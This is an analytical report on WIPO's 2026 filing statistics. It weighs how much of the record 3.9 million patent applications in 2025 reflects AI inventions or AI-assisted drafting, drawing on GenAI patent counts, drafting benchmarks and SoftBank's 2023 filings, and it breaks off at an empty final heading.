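# Is AI Influencing Patent, Trademark and Design Filings? The WIPO Report of November 2026

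## What WIPO reported and what it said about AI

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) is the United Nations agency for intellectual property. It runs the international systems for filing patents, trademarks and designs in several countries at once. It also collects filing statistics from patent and trademark offices around the world and publishes them each year in *World Intellectual Property Indicators*. The 2026 edition (WIPI 2026) came out on 18 November and covers filings made in 2025. According to WIPO (2026), applicants filed a record 3.9 million patent applications that year, 6% more than in 2024 and the fastest growth in nearly a decade.

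Two days later IPWatchdog, an American trade publication on intellectual property law, ran the headline "WIPO IP Indicators Report Says AI May Be Influencing Filings" in its weekly news roundup, *Other Barks & Bites for Friday, November 20* (Brachmann, 2026). The idea seems plausible, since companies patent the AI systems they build and language models can now draft technical and legal text. How true it is depends partly on what WIPO counts, which differs considerably between patents, trademarks and designs.

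### Patents, trademarks and designs

A patent application is a request to a patent office for exclusive rights in an invention. The applicant describes the invention and sets out, in numbered claims, what others would need permission to make, use or sell. An examiner compares the claims with earlier technology. The office may refuse the application, and many applicants give up before it decides. The 3.9 million figure therefore counts requests. WIPO reports granted patents separately, and a grant often comes years after the filing.

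Patents are also territorial, so an American patent has no force in Japan. A company that wants to protect one new battery in the United States, Japan and Germany will usually end up with an application in each, and the world total includes all three. To get closer to the number of inventions, statisticians group all the applications that cover the same invention, in one or more countries, into a patent family. The Belarusian intellectual property office, passing on a WIPO announcement, described families as "a widely used measure of new inventions" (NCIP, 2026). The 2025 record is for applications, which can rise because people invent more, split the same work into more applications, or take the same invention to more countries.

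Applicants often seek patents abroad through a PCT application, a single international application under the Patent Cooperation Treaty that keeps open the option of seeking patents in many countries. They normally file it within a year of a first national application, and in most countries they have until 30 months after that first application to decide whether to seek a patent there. WIPO administers the treaty, but each national or regional office decides whether to grant a patent. The world total includes a PCT application only after the applicant takes it to one of those offices, and it is counted once at each.

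A trademark is a sign, such as a name or a logo, that distinguishes one trader's goods or services from another's. Applicants have to state which goods and services they mean, and offices sort these into 45 international classes. Some offices accept a single application for many classes while others require a separate application for each, so counting applications would understate filing activity at the first group of offices. WIPO therefore uses the class count, which is the number of classes that applicants name. An application for a coffee brand that covers ground coffee, clothing and café services counts as three.

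Industrial designs protect the appearance of a product, such as the shape of a chair or the layout of icons on a screen. Here too, one application may contain several designs, and WIPO counts the designs. *World Intellectual Property Indicators 2025* reported 1.22 million design applications for 2024, containing 1.6 million designs.

The yearly report covers more than these three rights. WIPO's highlights of the 2025 edition also list utility models, plant varieties, deposits of microorganisms and geographical indications. Utility models are the most easily confused with patents. They also protect technical inventions, but for a shorter time and usually after a lighter examination, and WIPO leaves them out of the patent total.

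### The totals for 2025

The table compares the report's figures for 2025, as quoted in Xinhua's *Global patent filings hit record high in 2025, China leads* (2026), with the 2024 figures WIPO published a year earlier. The growth rates are based on WIPO's unrounded data, so they don't exactly match rates calculated from the rounded totals.

| Right | Unit | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
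| Patents | applications | 3.7 million | 3.9 million | +6% |
| Trademarks | classes named in applications | 15.2 million | 15.9 million | +4.1% |
| Designs | designs contained in applications | 1.6 million | 1.5 million | −4.3% |

Patent applications rose 6% in 2025, which is roughly 220,000 more than in 2024. Growth had already picked up in 2024. WIPO put that year's increase at 4.9%, the fastest since 2018 and the fifth annual rise in a row. WIPO's phrase "nearly a decade" also implies that patent filings grew at least as fast in the mid-2010s as in 2025, several years before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Growth of 6% is unusual, but it can happen without generative AI (GenAI), the kind of AI that produces text, images, code or other content.

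Trademark filings were flat in 2024, then rose in 2025 to about 5.4% above their pre-pandemic level. According to Xinhua, WIPO interpreted the rebound as a sign of renewed business activity. Design filings fell after two years of growth. AI could still be influencing all three kinds of filing, since it need not affect every right equally, but because two rose and one fell, it matters which filings WIPO had in mind.

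### WIPO's remarks and the headlines

In Brachmann's headline, "filings" could refer to patents, trademarks, designs or all three, and "influencing" could mean an increase or a decrease. "May be" also leaves open whether AI had any effect. The wording is IPWatchdog's own and is not a quotation from WIPO.

WIPO's own comments about AI in November were more general. The summary at the top of its press release covers the record, the growth rate and India's first year above 100,000 applications, but not AI. The remark on AI came from its Director General, Daren Tang, who said that despite the uncertainties of 2025 "the IP system continued to power on". In Xinhua's paraphrase, he added that companies are investing in technology-driven growth and countries are embracing innovation as a catalyst for development, with AI and other digital technologies accelerating these trends. Wang Lu (王露, 2026)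 wrote in Xinhua's Chinese-language dispatch, *2025年全球专利申请量创新高 中国大幅领先*, that Tang made the remark in the report itself.

Xinhua's translators chose different verbs for what AI does. In the English version AI is "accelerating" the trends, in Xinhua's *Les dépôts mondiaux de demandes de brevet atteignent un niveau record* (2026) it reinforces them, and in Wang's Chinese version it gives them strong momentum. In all three, "these trends" are companies' investment and governments' interest in innovation. Tang did not say in any version that AI raised the number of applications. It is reasonable to infer that AI encourages investment, that investment yields inventions, and that companies file applications for some of them, but the remark as Xinhua reported it includes no figure for any of these steps. Tang also named "other digital technologies" alongside AI.

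The agency head's remark is a comment on the setting in which the numbers arose, and filing totals alone could not confirm or refute it. The same is true of a statement in WIPO's 2025 edition, which presented the growth in filings as a sign that buyers and sellers trust the intellectual property system. That may well be so, but filings could also grow among applicants who trust the system very little and file to protect themselves against competitors.

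Some of the press went further. On 19 November, the Portuguese business magazine Executive Digest ran a story with the news agency Lusa, *Pedidos globais de patentes batem recordes impulsionados pela IA* (2026), whose headline translates as "Global patent applications break records, driven by AI". The story's opening sentence is weaker, stating only that the rise of technologies "such as" AI "contributed" to the record. A factor can contribute to an increase without driving it, for example by accounting for a twentieth of it. The Chinese business news site 每经网 (2026) carried a state television text with the same headline and totals as Wang's, but it didn't mention AI. Within hours of the release, whether readers saw the record linked to AI thus depended on which outlet they read.

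WIPO had linked AI to filings more directly in March 2026 than Tang did in November, though for a much smaller set of filings. On 6 March it reported that PCT applications had risen by 0.7% in 2025. As the intellectual property office of Bosnia and Herzegovina relayed it in *WIPO report on filings in 2025* (2026), WIPO described digital technologies as an engine of innovation and said that growing investment in AI, and its deployment, were "helping to fuel this growth". The statement had a recognisable basis, since international applications were growing quickly in digital communication and semiconductors.

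Even so, news coverage broadened the claim. The headline of telecomlive's *AI investments fuelling global patent growth* is about patents worldwide, but the story links the surge in AI investment to two fields of technology. It also reports a narrower point from WIPO's chief economist, Carsten Fink, that innovation was strong in digital technologies even though overall growth was modest. Fink's observation concerns the mix of international applications. It could be true even if their total had not grown, and it gives little reason to think that AI explains the 6% rise in the worldwide total, which is some fourteen times as large.

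### How WIPO counts

National and regional offices, not WIPO, receive the 3.9 million applications, and they report their figures to WIPO every year. WIPO's release on *World Intellectual Property Indicators* 2025 says the statistics cover around 150 offices. Some report late, some send only part of what WIPO asks for, and a few send nothing. WIPO fills these gaps with estimates based on the office's figures for other years, then adds everything up. The world totals are therefore estimates, although they rest mostly on actual counts. Wang used the word "estimated" for the 15.9 million trademark classes.

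The trademark figures suggest how much WIPO's totals can change after publication. WIPO's release on the 2025 edition put trademark growth in 2024 at −0.1%, while Xinhua's account of the 2026 edition put it at 0.1%. The most likely reason is that late reports replaced some of the estimates, though the news report could also contain an error. The difference of 0.2 percentage points is about 30,000 classes out of more than 15 million. Revisions of that size can turn a tiny fall into a tiny rise, but they could not produce a 6% increase in patent applications. Missing reports are also less of a concern for patents, because applicants in China alone accounted for nearly half of the world total and the offices that fail to report tend to be small.

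WIPO can break the total down by office, which shows where applicants filed, or by origin, which shows where they reside. If a company based in Seoul files at the United States patent office, the application counts toward the American figure by office and the Korean figure by origin. The national rankings in the November coverage were counts by origin; Wang wrote of innovators "residing in" China, the United States, Japan and South Korea. Origin depends on where the applicant resides, not the inventor, and the applicant is often a company, so an invention from a laboratory in Bangalore may count as American if the American parent company files for it.

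A writer who mixes counts by origin with counts by office can easily mistake one cause of growth for another. If law firms and companies in one country adopt AI drafting tools sooner than those elsewhere, the effect should appear in the count by origin, which includes the applications those companies file abroad. If a patent office cuts its fees or changes its rules, the effect should appear in that office's count, among both local and foreign applicants.

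### Why the technology figures stop at 2024

Checking what the additional applications were about would be the most direct way to look for AI in the 2025 record, but WIPI 2026 has no technology figures for that year. Its latest, as Xinhua noted, are for 2024, when computer technology was the largest field, with 13% of all published patent applications.

The reason is the publication lag. Patent offices normally keep a new application secret until 18 months after the first filing for the invention. Until then, outsiders cannot read it or see which technical classes the office has assigned to it, so WIPO cannot include it in a table of technologies. A first filing made on the last day of 2024 would normally have been published around the end of June 2026, early enough for a report in November, but one made on the last day of 2025 will normally be published around the end of June 2027. When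 WIPI 2026 appeared, the normal timetable covered inventions first filed up to the middle of May 2025. Some applications become public sooner, because the applicant asks for early publication or because they repeat an invention first filed elsewhere months before. These applications are not a random sample, so a table based on them could mislead.

Offices can count new patent applications immediately because they need only the date of receipt, so WIPO could report a total for 2025 even though its technology figures ended in 2024. Trademark figures have no comparable delay, because applicants name the classes when they file and offices publish the applications much sooner.

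So nobody outside the patent offices can yet say which technologies grew in the year whose growth prompted the headlines. Figures for 2024, just before that growth, suggest that computing was not the only part of the patent system that was expanding. Using a new method, WIPO counted about 613,000 applications related to green technologies in 2024, with batteries and other energy storage as the largest group. This was up 8.8%, compared with 4.9% for all patent applications. The comparison is rough because the green technology figure depends on a classification of published documents, while the overall figure comes from the offices' own counts of applications received.

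"Computer technology" is a poor proxy for AI. The field includes data storage, processors, security software and much else unrelated to machine learning, and it misses AI inventions in areas such as medical imaging and vehicle control. Counting AI inventions means waiting the same 18 months for applications to be published, then searching them for particular classes and terms.

### AI as subject and AI as tool

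The phrase "AI is influencing filings" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the invention is itself an AI technology, such as a new way to train a language model or to reduce the computation it needs. It can also mean that AI helped someone find the invention or write the application, whatever the invention is about. A chemist might use a model to pick out promising materials for a battery, or a patent attorney might use one to draft the claims for a bicycle lock, but a count of AI patents would include neither application.

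Statisticians can count patent applications whose subject is AI, because offices classify applications by what the invention is and the text describes it. WIPO has made such counts, most recently in *GenAI Innovation Soaring, With Patent Activity Nearly Tripling in Two Years*, a July 2026 release. The classes do not record how an inventor arrived at an idea or how an attorney drafted the text, so evidence about AI as a tool has to come from elsewhere, such as surveys of patent attorneys or changes in the language of applications.

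When AI is used as a tool, the job it does also matters, even though each extra application raises the total by one. If a model helps a chemist find a better battery material, the extra application reflects a new invention. If it only makes the attorney's drafting cheaper, the company may file for an idea that it would not previously have tried to patent.

Some applications exist because of AI but fit neither description. Demand for data centers gives companies a reason to develop and patent faster network equipment and better cooling, although a cooling system is not an AI technology and its designers may never have used AI. WIPO's March statement about investment in AI seems to be largely about such effects and about AI as the subject of applications. Tang's November remark and IPWatchdog's headline are both broad enough to cover all three kinds of influence.

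## The view that there are more AI inventions to protect

AI can raise patent filings most directly through research, as more money for AI leads to more inventions to protect. This explanation mainly concerns applications for AI inventions. It doesn't depend on changes in how attorneys draft applications or what governments reward.

In *Global AI Patent Surge*, the American law firm Foley & Lardner argues that GenAI applications are not speculative and that their "sheer volume reflects genuine trends in inventiveness". The firm has an interest here, because it advises clients on patents. It also concedes that many applications will face validity challenges. Still, the volume is large, and a great deal of money has gone into the technology.

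### Spending on research

WIPO publishes figures on that money in its Global Innovation Index, a yearly ranking of economies. According to Xinhua's *AI reshapes innovation investment as deep-science startups boom* (2026), WIPO put business spending on research and development (R&D) at a record $1.5 trillion in 2025, up 5.8%, and named software, AI and defence research as the drivers. Wang (王, 2026) noted in *世界知识产权组织报告：人工智能正在重塑创新投资* that the increase is adjusted for inflation.

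Patent applications rose 6% in the same year. If companies filed as many applications per dollar of research as before, larger research budgets could explain nearly all of the growth in filings. Some of that growth would then be due to AI, to the extent that AI prompted the additional research, but WIPO's figures, as Xinhua reported them, don't separate AI's part from that of software and defence.

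The match is weaker over a longer period. Quoting WIPO's release of the previous year, The IPKat's *The Global Innovation Index (GII) 2025* (2025) gives growth in all R&D, including that of governments and universities, as 4.4% in 2023 and 2.9% in 2024. Patent filings, however, grew faster in 2024 than in 2023. A one-year delay between research and filing doesn't explain this, because the weak R&D growth of 2024 came just before the fastest growth in filings in nearly a decade. Business R&D may have changed differently from the total, but one year of similar growth rates is weak evidence that spending and filings move together.

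Total R&D grew by a little over 3.3% in 2025, about half as fast as patent applications. WIPO had forecast 2.3%, and the AI boom may be the reason growth was higher. But the heading for the year's investment figures in WIPO's *Global Innovation Index 2026* (2026) describes growth as "mostly below trend", which fits poorly with an exceptional year for patents.

AI's influence is much clearer in venture capital, the money that investors put into young companies in return for a stake. Venture capital rose 28% in 2025 to $510 billion, and AI companies took 53% of the value of all deals. In the first half of 2026 their share was 77%, according to Wang. But the number of deals fell for the fourth year in a row, so investors were giving larger sums to fewer companies. A company that raises ten times as much money can spend it on chips, and will not necessarily file ten times as many patent applications.

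Some of the best-known AI companies file few patent applications. *Inventing AI* (2026), a yearly report by the patent data company IFI CLAIMS, counts 35 applications worldwide by OpenAI in 2025 and 8 by Anthropic, compared with 2,162 AI applications by Samsung. IFI CLAIMS found no patents on DeepSeek's technology and none at all for xAI. WIPO interprets OpenAI's small portfolio as a sign that the company relies on trade secrets and speed. If AI research is raising patent filings, most of the increase must come from established companies, universities and public bodies that patent routinely.

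### WIPO's count of GenAI inventions

WIPO's *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (July 2026) identifies those organizations. It extends WIPO's 2024 report, *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, and uses the same method. Patent offices had no single class for GenAI, so WIPO and the analytics firm EconSight had to identify the GenAI patents themselves.

They began with a deliberately wide search. They looked for terms such as "generative adversarial network" in patent texts, limiting some of these searches to selected technical classes, and gave EconSight's AI search tool about a hundred prompts describing uses of GenAI, from drug creation to bookkeeping. They then sorted the results with BERT, a language model developed by Google, which they had trained on examples of GenAI patents and on near misses, such as machine learning patents that did not involve generating anything. Finally, they counted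 each patent family once, in the year its first document was published, and generally left out utility models.

In a test on a sample, four-fifths of the patents BERT labelled as GenAI were correctly labelled (a precision of 0.8), and it identified nine-tenths of the actual GenAI patents (a recall of 0.9). Correcting for both errors would reduce a count of 37,800 families to about 33,600. The correction would not change the growth rate if the error rates stayed constant, but the test dates from 2024, before most of the current applications became public.

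WIPO counted 14,080 GenAI patent families published in 2023, 18,862 in 2024 and 37,808 in 2025. Most of the increase came in 2025. WIPO attributes the increase to research that followed the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and the timing fits, given the usual lag between filing and publication.

The types of model in the patents changed as well. In 2023 the largest group was generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces images and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, went from 881 patent families that year to more than 14,100 in 2025, while diffusion models, which underlie many image generators, went from 441 to nearly 4,000. Researchers had already shifted toward the same types of model. The change in the mix is probably the best evidence that the patents follow the technology, since a general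 increase in filing would have left the mix roughly as it was.

China-based inventors accounted for over 43,000 of the roughly 56,700 families published in 2024 and 2025. The United States came second, and its count rose from about 1,185 families in 2023 to over 4,380 in 2025. Japan overtook South Korea for third place, largely because of SoftBank. India was fifth, and Germany passed the United Kingdom to become the leading European country.

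After SoftBank, the largest owners over the whole period since 2014 are Tencent, the insurer Ping An, and Baidu. The top 25 also includes Ant Group, a financial technology company, and the telephone companies China Mobile and NTT. State Grid, which runs most of China's electricity network, holds 1,144 GenAI families, of which 853 appeared in 2024 and 2025. WIPO links them to uses such as planning maintenance and running the grid more efficiently. Daren Tang drew attention to this spread into finance, telecommunications and infrastructure when WIPO released the study. The spread considerably strengthens the case that there are more AI inventions to protect, because the pool of applicants extends beyond software companies to insurers and power companies, which can add filings in many industries at once as they adapt the technology to their own problems.

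Patent grants also support this view, at least worldwide. IFI CLAIMS's *AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone* (2026) reports that offices granted 107,279 AI patents in 2025, up 83% in three years. Those applications passed whatever examination the office required, so the growth was not limited to filings. In the United States, though, AI grants were about 7% below their 2023 level, even as grants for GenAI rose 11% in a year. IFI CLAIMS's *IFI spring newsletter 2026* (2026) also reports a 9% fall in American patent applications of all kinds after a record in 2024. On this evidence, the United States was not contributing to the growth in patents, although it was attracting many of the largest AI investments.

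### From GenAI to AI as a whole

GenAI alone is too small to explain much of the rise in patent applications worldwide. The number of published GenAI patent families rose by about 19,000 between 2024 and 2025, while patent applications rose by roughly 220,000. Explaining more of the rise requires including other kinds of AI, such as image recognition, speech recognition and systems that control machines.

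WIPO reports "almost 230,000" AI-related families in 2023 and "more than 435,000" in the latest count, a rise of roughly 205,000 in two years, or 37% a year. Its GenAI figures give about the same totals. The 14,080 GenAI families in 2023 were 6.1% of all AI families, which implies about 231,000 in total, and the 37,808 in the latest count were 8.7%, which implies about 435,000.

The 8.7% used in the second calculation refers to 2025 alone, as the main text of WIPO's report makes clear. The summary gives the percentage immediately after a combined total for 2024 and 2025, and applying it to that total would wrongly give about 650,000 AI families.

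It is harder to tell whether WIPO defined AI the same way in both publications. The 2026 study relies on the appendix to the 2024 report, which gives the searches for GenAI and for each type of model but not for AI as a whole. The 2026 study repeats the earlier figure of 6.1% for 2023, perhaps because the definition stayed the same or because WIPO copied the figure without recalculating it.

In either case the definition must be broad. Even if each family contains only one application, the 435,000 families equal about a ninth of a year's patent applications worldwide, while computer technology as a whole made up only 13% of published applications in 2024. WIPO's AI category probably includes many inventions from other fields in which a trained model is one component, such as a scanner that uses a model to sharpen its images.

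IFI CLAIMS, which also supplied patent data for WIPO's study, counted far fewer AI applications for 2025, at 209,518. Every family contains at least one application, so the two counts must differ in definition or coverage. IFI CLAIMS describes these applications as filed in 2025, but many of that year's filings were still secret when it published the figure in July 2026, so it more likely counted applications published in 2025. It classifies 23% of them, or about 48,000, as GenAI, which is more than WIPO's count of GenAI families. The two organizations' GenAI counts are fairly close, but they differ widely on what else counts as AI.

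### Old filings, small families and loose labels

Most families published in 2025 come from applications filed in 2023 and 2024. WIPO notes that some offices, including China's, publish sooner on average, so part of the count is more recent. Still, most of the 205,000 additional families come from applications filed before the record year, so using them to explain 2025 means assuming that the trend continued.

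AI inventions can explain why 2025 was exceptional only if AI filings grew by more in 2025 than in 2024. Total applications grew by about 173,000 in 2024 and 220,000 in 2025. If AI added 100,000 in each year, it would account for a good part of the growth in both years but none of the acceleration. AI filings may well have grown by more in 2025, since GenAI publications doubled that year, but the applications that would prove it are only now becoming public.

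Counting families could also understate AI's contribution, because one family can contain several applications. The understatement is probably small for GenAI, since only about 9% of the GenAI families published in 2025 had appeared in two or more jurisdictions. If those averaged four applications each, which is a guess, the average for all GenAI families would be about 1.3.

Applicants tend to pay for protection abroad only when they expect an invention to be worth something. International GenAI families grew by 71%, from 1,931 in 2023 to 3,297 in 2025, while all GenAI families grew by 169%. The gap should narrow, because applicants will still seek protection abroad for some recent inventions. Even so, growth of 71% in two years is very fast and difficult to explain by a change of vocabulary.

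Applicants' choice of words can inflate the larger counts. A company that has sold fraud detection software for years can describe its next version as AI, which adds the invention to the AI count even though the company would have applied for the patent anyway. WIPO's 2024 report acknowledged that many patents use generic terms without defining the underlying technology. It also pointed out that there is little difference between "an image generated by AI" and a statement that AI was used somewhere in producing an image. WIPO's search for language model patents includes the full description, where an attorney can mention such models in passing. WIPO then uses BERT to remove some of these cases, but BERT also relies only on the text.

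Recent GenAI patents are more specific, and applicants now usually name the kind of model they use. WIPO's counts for five types of model add up to the equivalent of 31% of GenAI families in 2023 and 69% in 2025, with some double counting. The change may reflect better technical detail, or only how familiar the phrase "large language model" has become. WIPO suspects a change of wording in one case, "autoregressive models", an older and broader term that also covers language models.

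The incentive to label an invention as AI varies by country. According to Foley & Lardner, American examiners often treat AI claims as unpatentable abstract ideas carried out on ordinary computers, while the rules in China, Japan and South Korea are more permissive. American applicants therefore have some reason to play down the AI in their inventions. Relabelling is probably a bigger issue in the Asian countries, where most of the patent families originate.

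### How much of the growth this could explain

The AI share of filings can rise quickly while AI adds much less to the world total, because relabelled applications and AI inventions that replace others don't increase that total. An engineer who moves from conventional software to machine learning, for example, may file just as many applications as before. Something similar happened to venture capital in 2024, when the total would have shrunk without large American deals and investment in GenAI, according to a WIPO release quoted by The IPKat.

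The table's rough estimates for 2025 assume that filings followed the trend in published documents and that each of WIPO's families contains one application. The last column also assumes that half of the additional AI applications were relabelled or replaced other applications.

| What counts as AI, and its assumed growth | Additional applications in 2025 | Share of the 220,000 increase | Share if half are not truly extra |
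|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI, WIPO: same rise as from 2024 to 2025 | 19,000 | 9% | 4% |
| All AI, IFI CLAIMS: ten-year average growth of 29% | 47,000 | 21% | 11% |
| All AI, WIPO: average yearly rise since 2023 | 102,000 | 47% | 23% |
| All AI, WIPO: growth of 37% a year continues | 163,000 | 74% | 37% |

If WIPO's AI families contained 1.3 applications each, as the GenAI families might, the third row would rise to about 60% and the fourth to nearly 100%. AI inventions could therefore account for almost the entire increase, but only with the broad definition, continued rapid growth and no replacement or relabelling. The last assumption is the least believable, because many applicants are large organizations that were already patenting heavily before they turned to AI.

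A contribution of between a tenth and a half of the 2025 increase seems more reasonable. Even a tenth would be substantial for one area of technology, though it would leave most of the increase to other causes.

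## The view that AI makes applications easier to produce

AI inventions account for at most about half of the 2025 increase in patent applications, and they can't explain additional applications in unrelated fields, such as bicycle locks. The use of AI to draft applications could explain those. A patent application is a long, formulaic legal document, and language models produce that kind of text in minutes. If this makes applying cheaper, companies may apply for inventions they used to consider too minor to justify a lawyer's bill, and inventors who could not afford a lawyer may apply without one. Filings could then rise in every field, even if research spending did not.

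Drafting a patent application involves a lot of writing that AI could save. Jiang, Sun and Goetz (2026), in *Benchmarking Patent Drafting from Inventor-Style Disclosures*, examined about 9,400 granted patents and found that they averaged about 11,200 tokens (roughly 8,000 words), with nearly 20 claims and about seven drawings. The claims took up a seventh of the text, and most of the rest was technical description. Mudhiganti, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Patentformer*, cite an average drafting cost of more than $10,000 for a moderately complex patent, although that estimate dates from 2015.

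### From an idea to a filed application

Suppose an engineer at a small company wants to patent a bicycle lock that tightens when pulled. The idea may have started in a conversation with a chatbot, which can suggest a dozen latch designs in a minute. Someone still has to decide which would work and sell, and patent offices expect the application to name a human inventor.

The engineer then writes an invention disclosure, which informally describes the problem and the solution. A patent attorney reads it and asks questions. A language model can turn scattered notes into an orderly disclosure and point out gaps, but the engineer has to supply the facts, such as whether the spring held when tested in the workshop.

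The next step is the prior-art search, which looks for earlier publications that describe the same lock or make it obvious. A keyword search for "lock" can miss a patent that calls the object a "securing device", whereas a language model can search by meaning and summarise what it finds. 박 (2026), *[기고] 소프트뱅크의 특허 폭탄, AI 시대 새로운 전쟁이 시작됐다*, an opinion piece by a Korean adjunct professor, lists this search among the jobs that generative AI can largely automate. A person should still read the closest documents and judge how much is left to claim. Better searching can also reduce filings, since a company that finds its lock in an earlier patent will probably drop the application.

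The attorney must then decide how much to claim. A claim to any lock with a spring would cover locks that already exist, while a claim that specifies the type of steel would let a competitor avoid the patent by using another type. A model can write many well-formed claims between these extremes. Which one to choose depends on the earlier patents, the competitors' products and the company's plans.

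The description is the part of the application best suited to AI. It has to support every feature in the claims and explain the lock well enough for others in the trade to make it, and it often covers alternatives such as a chain or a cable. A model can write all of this from the claims and a short explanation. Someone who understands the lock must check the draft closely, because applicants generally cannot add technical content after filing. If the draft leaves out the part that makes the lock tighten, the company may have to file a new application with a later filing date.

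Drawings need numbered parts that match the text. Mudhiganti and colleagues describe drawings as expensive and laborious. Their system starts from drawings that a person has already made, as do the systems that Jiang and colleagues tested. The engineer's design software may supply the views, but someone has to number the parts and check them against the description. Filing consists mostly of forms and payment. Software can complete the forms, but the applicant authorises them, pays the fees and bears the consequences of mistakes.

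AI can shorten almost every step of preparing an application, and it saves the most time on the description. The work left for people is mostly checking and making decisions. Careful companies will still pay for that work, but a company can skip much of it and file anyway, which adds to the number of applications worldwide.

### Names, logos and product shapes

Trademark applications contain no technical description, so AI saves less drafting work. It can help more with the brand itself, since a chatbot can propose hundreds of names for the lock and an image generator can produce logos for each. The applicant still has to check whether another company already uses something similar. Many small businesses may feel confident enough to do this check with a chatbot and file without a lawyer.

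AI could also raise the class count without increasing the number of brands. If a lock maker asks a chatbot which goods and services to list in a trademark application, it may suggest bags and repair services as well as locks, and WIPO would count each additional class. Many offices charge for every class, which limits this effect.

Images are the core of a design application. A company can use AI to generate twenty versions of a lock's casing in an afternoon and apply for several of them. Designs should therefore be especially sensitive to AI, yet the number of designs fell in 2025. Generated images may have limited the fall, but they did not outweigh whatever caused it.

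### Tests of AI drafting

Tests published in 2025 mostly covered parts of the work. In *PATENTWRITER*, Shomee, Maity and Medya (2025) gave six models the first claim of American patents granted in 2022 and had them write the abstract, the short summary of the invention. They compared the results with the real abstracts using BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, and the averages were between 0.85 and 0.89 out of 1. However, an abstract is fairly easy to write from a claim, and the scores barely differed between models, with Llama 2, from 2023, slightly ahead of GPT-4.1, from 2025.

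Mudhiganti and colleagues, who work at Samsung, built a system that writes a patent application's description after an attorney has supplied the claims and drawings. One experienced patent writer scored thirty of its outputs, giving nearly full marks for legal quality but lower marks for technical quality and the treatment of the drawings. In five real uses, the system took an average of about 13 minutes, much faster than a person. However, one expert's scores are weak evidence of quality, and the times exclude the attorney's work before and after.

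Language models were weak on patent law. In *Can Large Language Models Understand As Well As Apply Patent Regulations*, Khera, Alamian and colleagues (2025) tested models released by early 2025 on true-or-false legal questions from the preliminary exam for European patent attorneys. The best model, OpenAI's o1, answered 82% correctly. Guessing would give 50%, and Khera and colleagues considered 90% necessary for professional work.

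Jiang and colleagues tested AI systems on most of the drafting job in August 2026. Companies keep real invention disclosures secret, so the researchers had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, create substitutes by rewriting granted patents in plain language, without claims or legal phrasing. These were about a tenth as long as the patents. Patent professionals checked a hundred and found almost no errors. The systems then had to turn 943 disclosures into complete sets of claims and descriptions. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, scored the results out of 100 by comparing them with the original patents.

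| System | Claims | Description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.1 | 85.0 |
| Patent-MAF | 86.7 | 85.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-72B | 80.7 | 81.1 |
| GPT-4o | 70.7 | 71.2 |

Patent-MAF is the researchers' own system and the only one in the table that used the drawings, which it drew on when writing the description. One model sorts the disclosure, two others draft the claims and the description, and a fourth step is meant to make the wording consistent. The models are freely available and a law firm can run them on its own computers, which matters because many firms cannot send an unpublished invention to an outside service. If the first model misses a key feature, the later ones don't recover it, and the claims and description still sometimes use different terms for the same part.

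The researchers also had a licensed patent attorney compare outputs in 60 cases. The attorney preferred GPT-5's output more often than Patent-MAF's on completeness, clarity and legality. DeepSeek-V3's scores are least reliable on legality, the criterion an attorney would care about most. Its choices matched the experts' only 62% of the time on legality, compared with 82% on completeness.

The test was easier than real drafting because each disclosure listed optional variants, which GPT-5-mini had taken from the narrower claims of the finished patent. In practice, the attorney often has to think of these variants or draw them out of the inventor. The models may also have seen some of the original patents during training. The test measured how closely the drafts resembled granted patents, not how many hours an attorney would save or whether an office would grant the claims.

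Even with these reservations, the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 is large. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so applicants had to use earlier models for more than half of the record year. Some of those were better than GPT-4o, but their drafts in early 2025 probably needed much more correction than AI drafts a year later. Models released in 2026 may draft even better, but applicants can't have used them for 2025 filings.

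An inventor without legal training may file a poor draft without noticing that its claims are too narrow to be worth anything, and the office will still count it as an application. 박 reports hearing that many more individuals in South Korea are using AI to file without an attorney, but gives no figures and dates the trend to 2026.

### SoftBank's applications of 2023

박 presents SoftBank, the Japanese telecommunications and investment group, as proof that AI has already changed how companies produce patent applications. WIPO's *Accelerating GenAI patenting activity* reports that SoftBank owns 2,985 GenAI patent families, almost all of which it filed in 2023, with publication in 2025.

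Given the usual publication lag, applications published in 2025 would date from the second half of 2023. SoftBank must have filed about 16 a day over that period, including weekends.

In June 2023 SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, told shareholders that he had produced 630 inventions in eight months and was aiming for 1,000 by the end of the year. Leo Lewis wrote in a Financial Times column (reposted by Today in the Markets as *Is Masayoshi Son's turn as inventor-in-chief really good for SoftBank?*) that many of the ideas apparently grew out of Son's late-night conversations with ChatGPT, and that staff and patent agents worked in shifts around the clock to process them. Son cheerfully admitted that most were useless. In a message in SoftBank's annual report, he wrote that most of the 630 ideas concerned superintelligent AI (SoftBank Group, 2023).

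ChatGPT therefore helped with at least some of the ideas, but the evidence suggests that people drafted the applications. Lewis describes people doing the work, and TelecomTV's *In the quest for AI immortality, Son also rises* reports that Son had set up and staffed five offices to file the patents. WIPO links the surge to SoftBank's broader investment in AI and doesn't suggest that AI wrote the applications. 박 infers that it did from the number of applications, but a rich company can also produce 3,000 by hiring enough people. GPT-4o, which scored much lower than GPT-5, did not yet exist in 2023.

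박 suspects that SoftBank filed many of the applications defensively, so that their publication would stop others from patenting the same ideas. Such applications need a clear description but not carefully judged claims, so they are cheaper to write than applications for strong patents, with or without AI.

SoftBank's applications count toward the 2023 total, so they didn't contribute to the growth in filings in 2025. They did contribute to the growth in published GenAI families, making up nearly a sixth of the increase between 2024 and 2025. Japan's count rose from 398 in 2023 to 3,835 in 2025, an average of 210% a year. Without SoftBank, it would have reached roughly 850, a rise of about 46% a year. Estimating GenAI filings in 2025 by projecting the worldwide increase forward therefore assumes that another company filed on the same scale as SoftBank.

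SoftBank sought more ideas in 2025 through a contest for students in Japan, which ran from August to October and offered a first prize of 10 million yen for ideas that use generative AI. Under SoftBank's rules, entrants could submit any number of ideas through an online form and transferred the right to patent them. The company's patent staff could then add further examples to an idea and file an application without showing the inventor the text. Entrants could consult AI but not simply submit its output, and SoftBank could use AI to summarise entries for the judges. The rules don't mention using AI to draft applications, although a company could easily add that to such a process. Any resulting applications filed in late 2025 would normally remain secret until the middle of 2027.

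### What cheaper drafting could add

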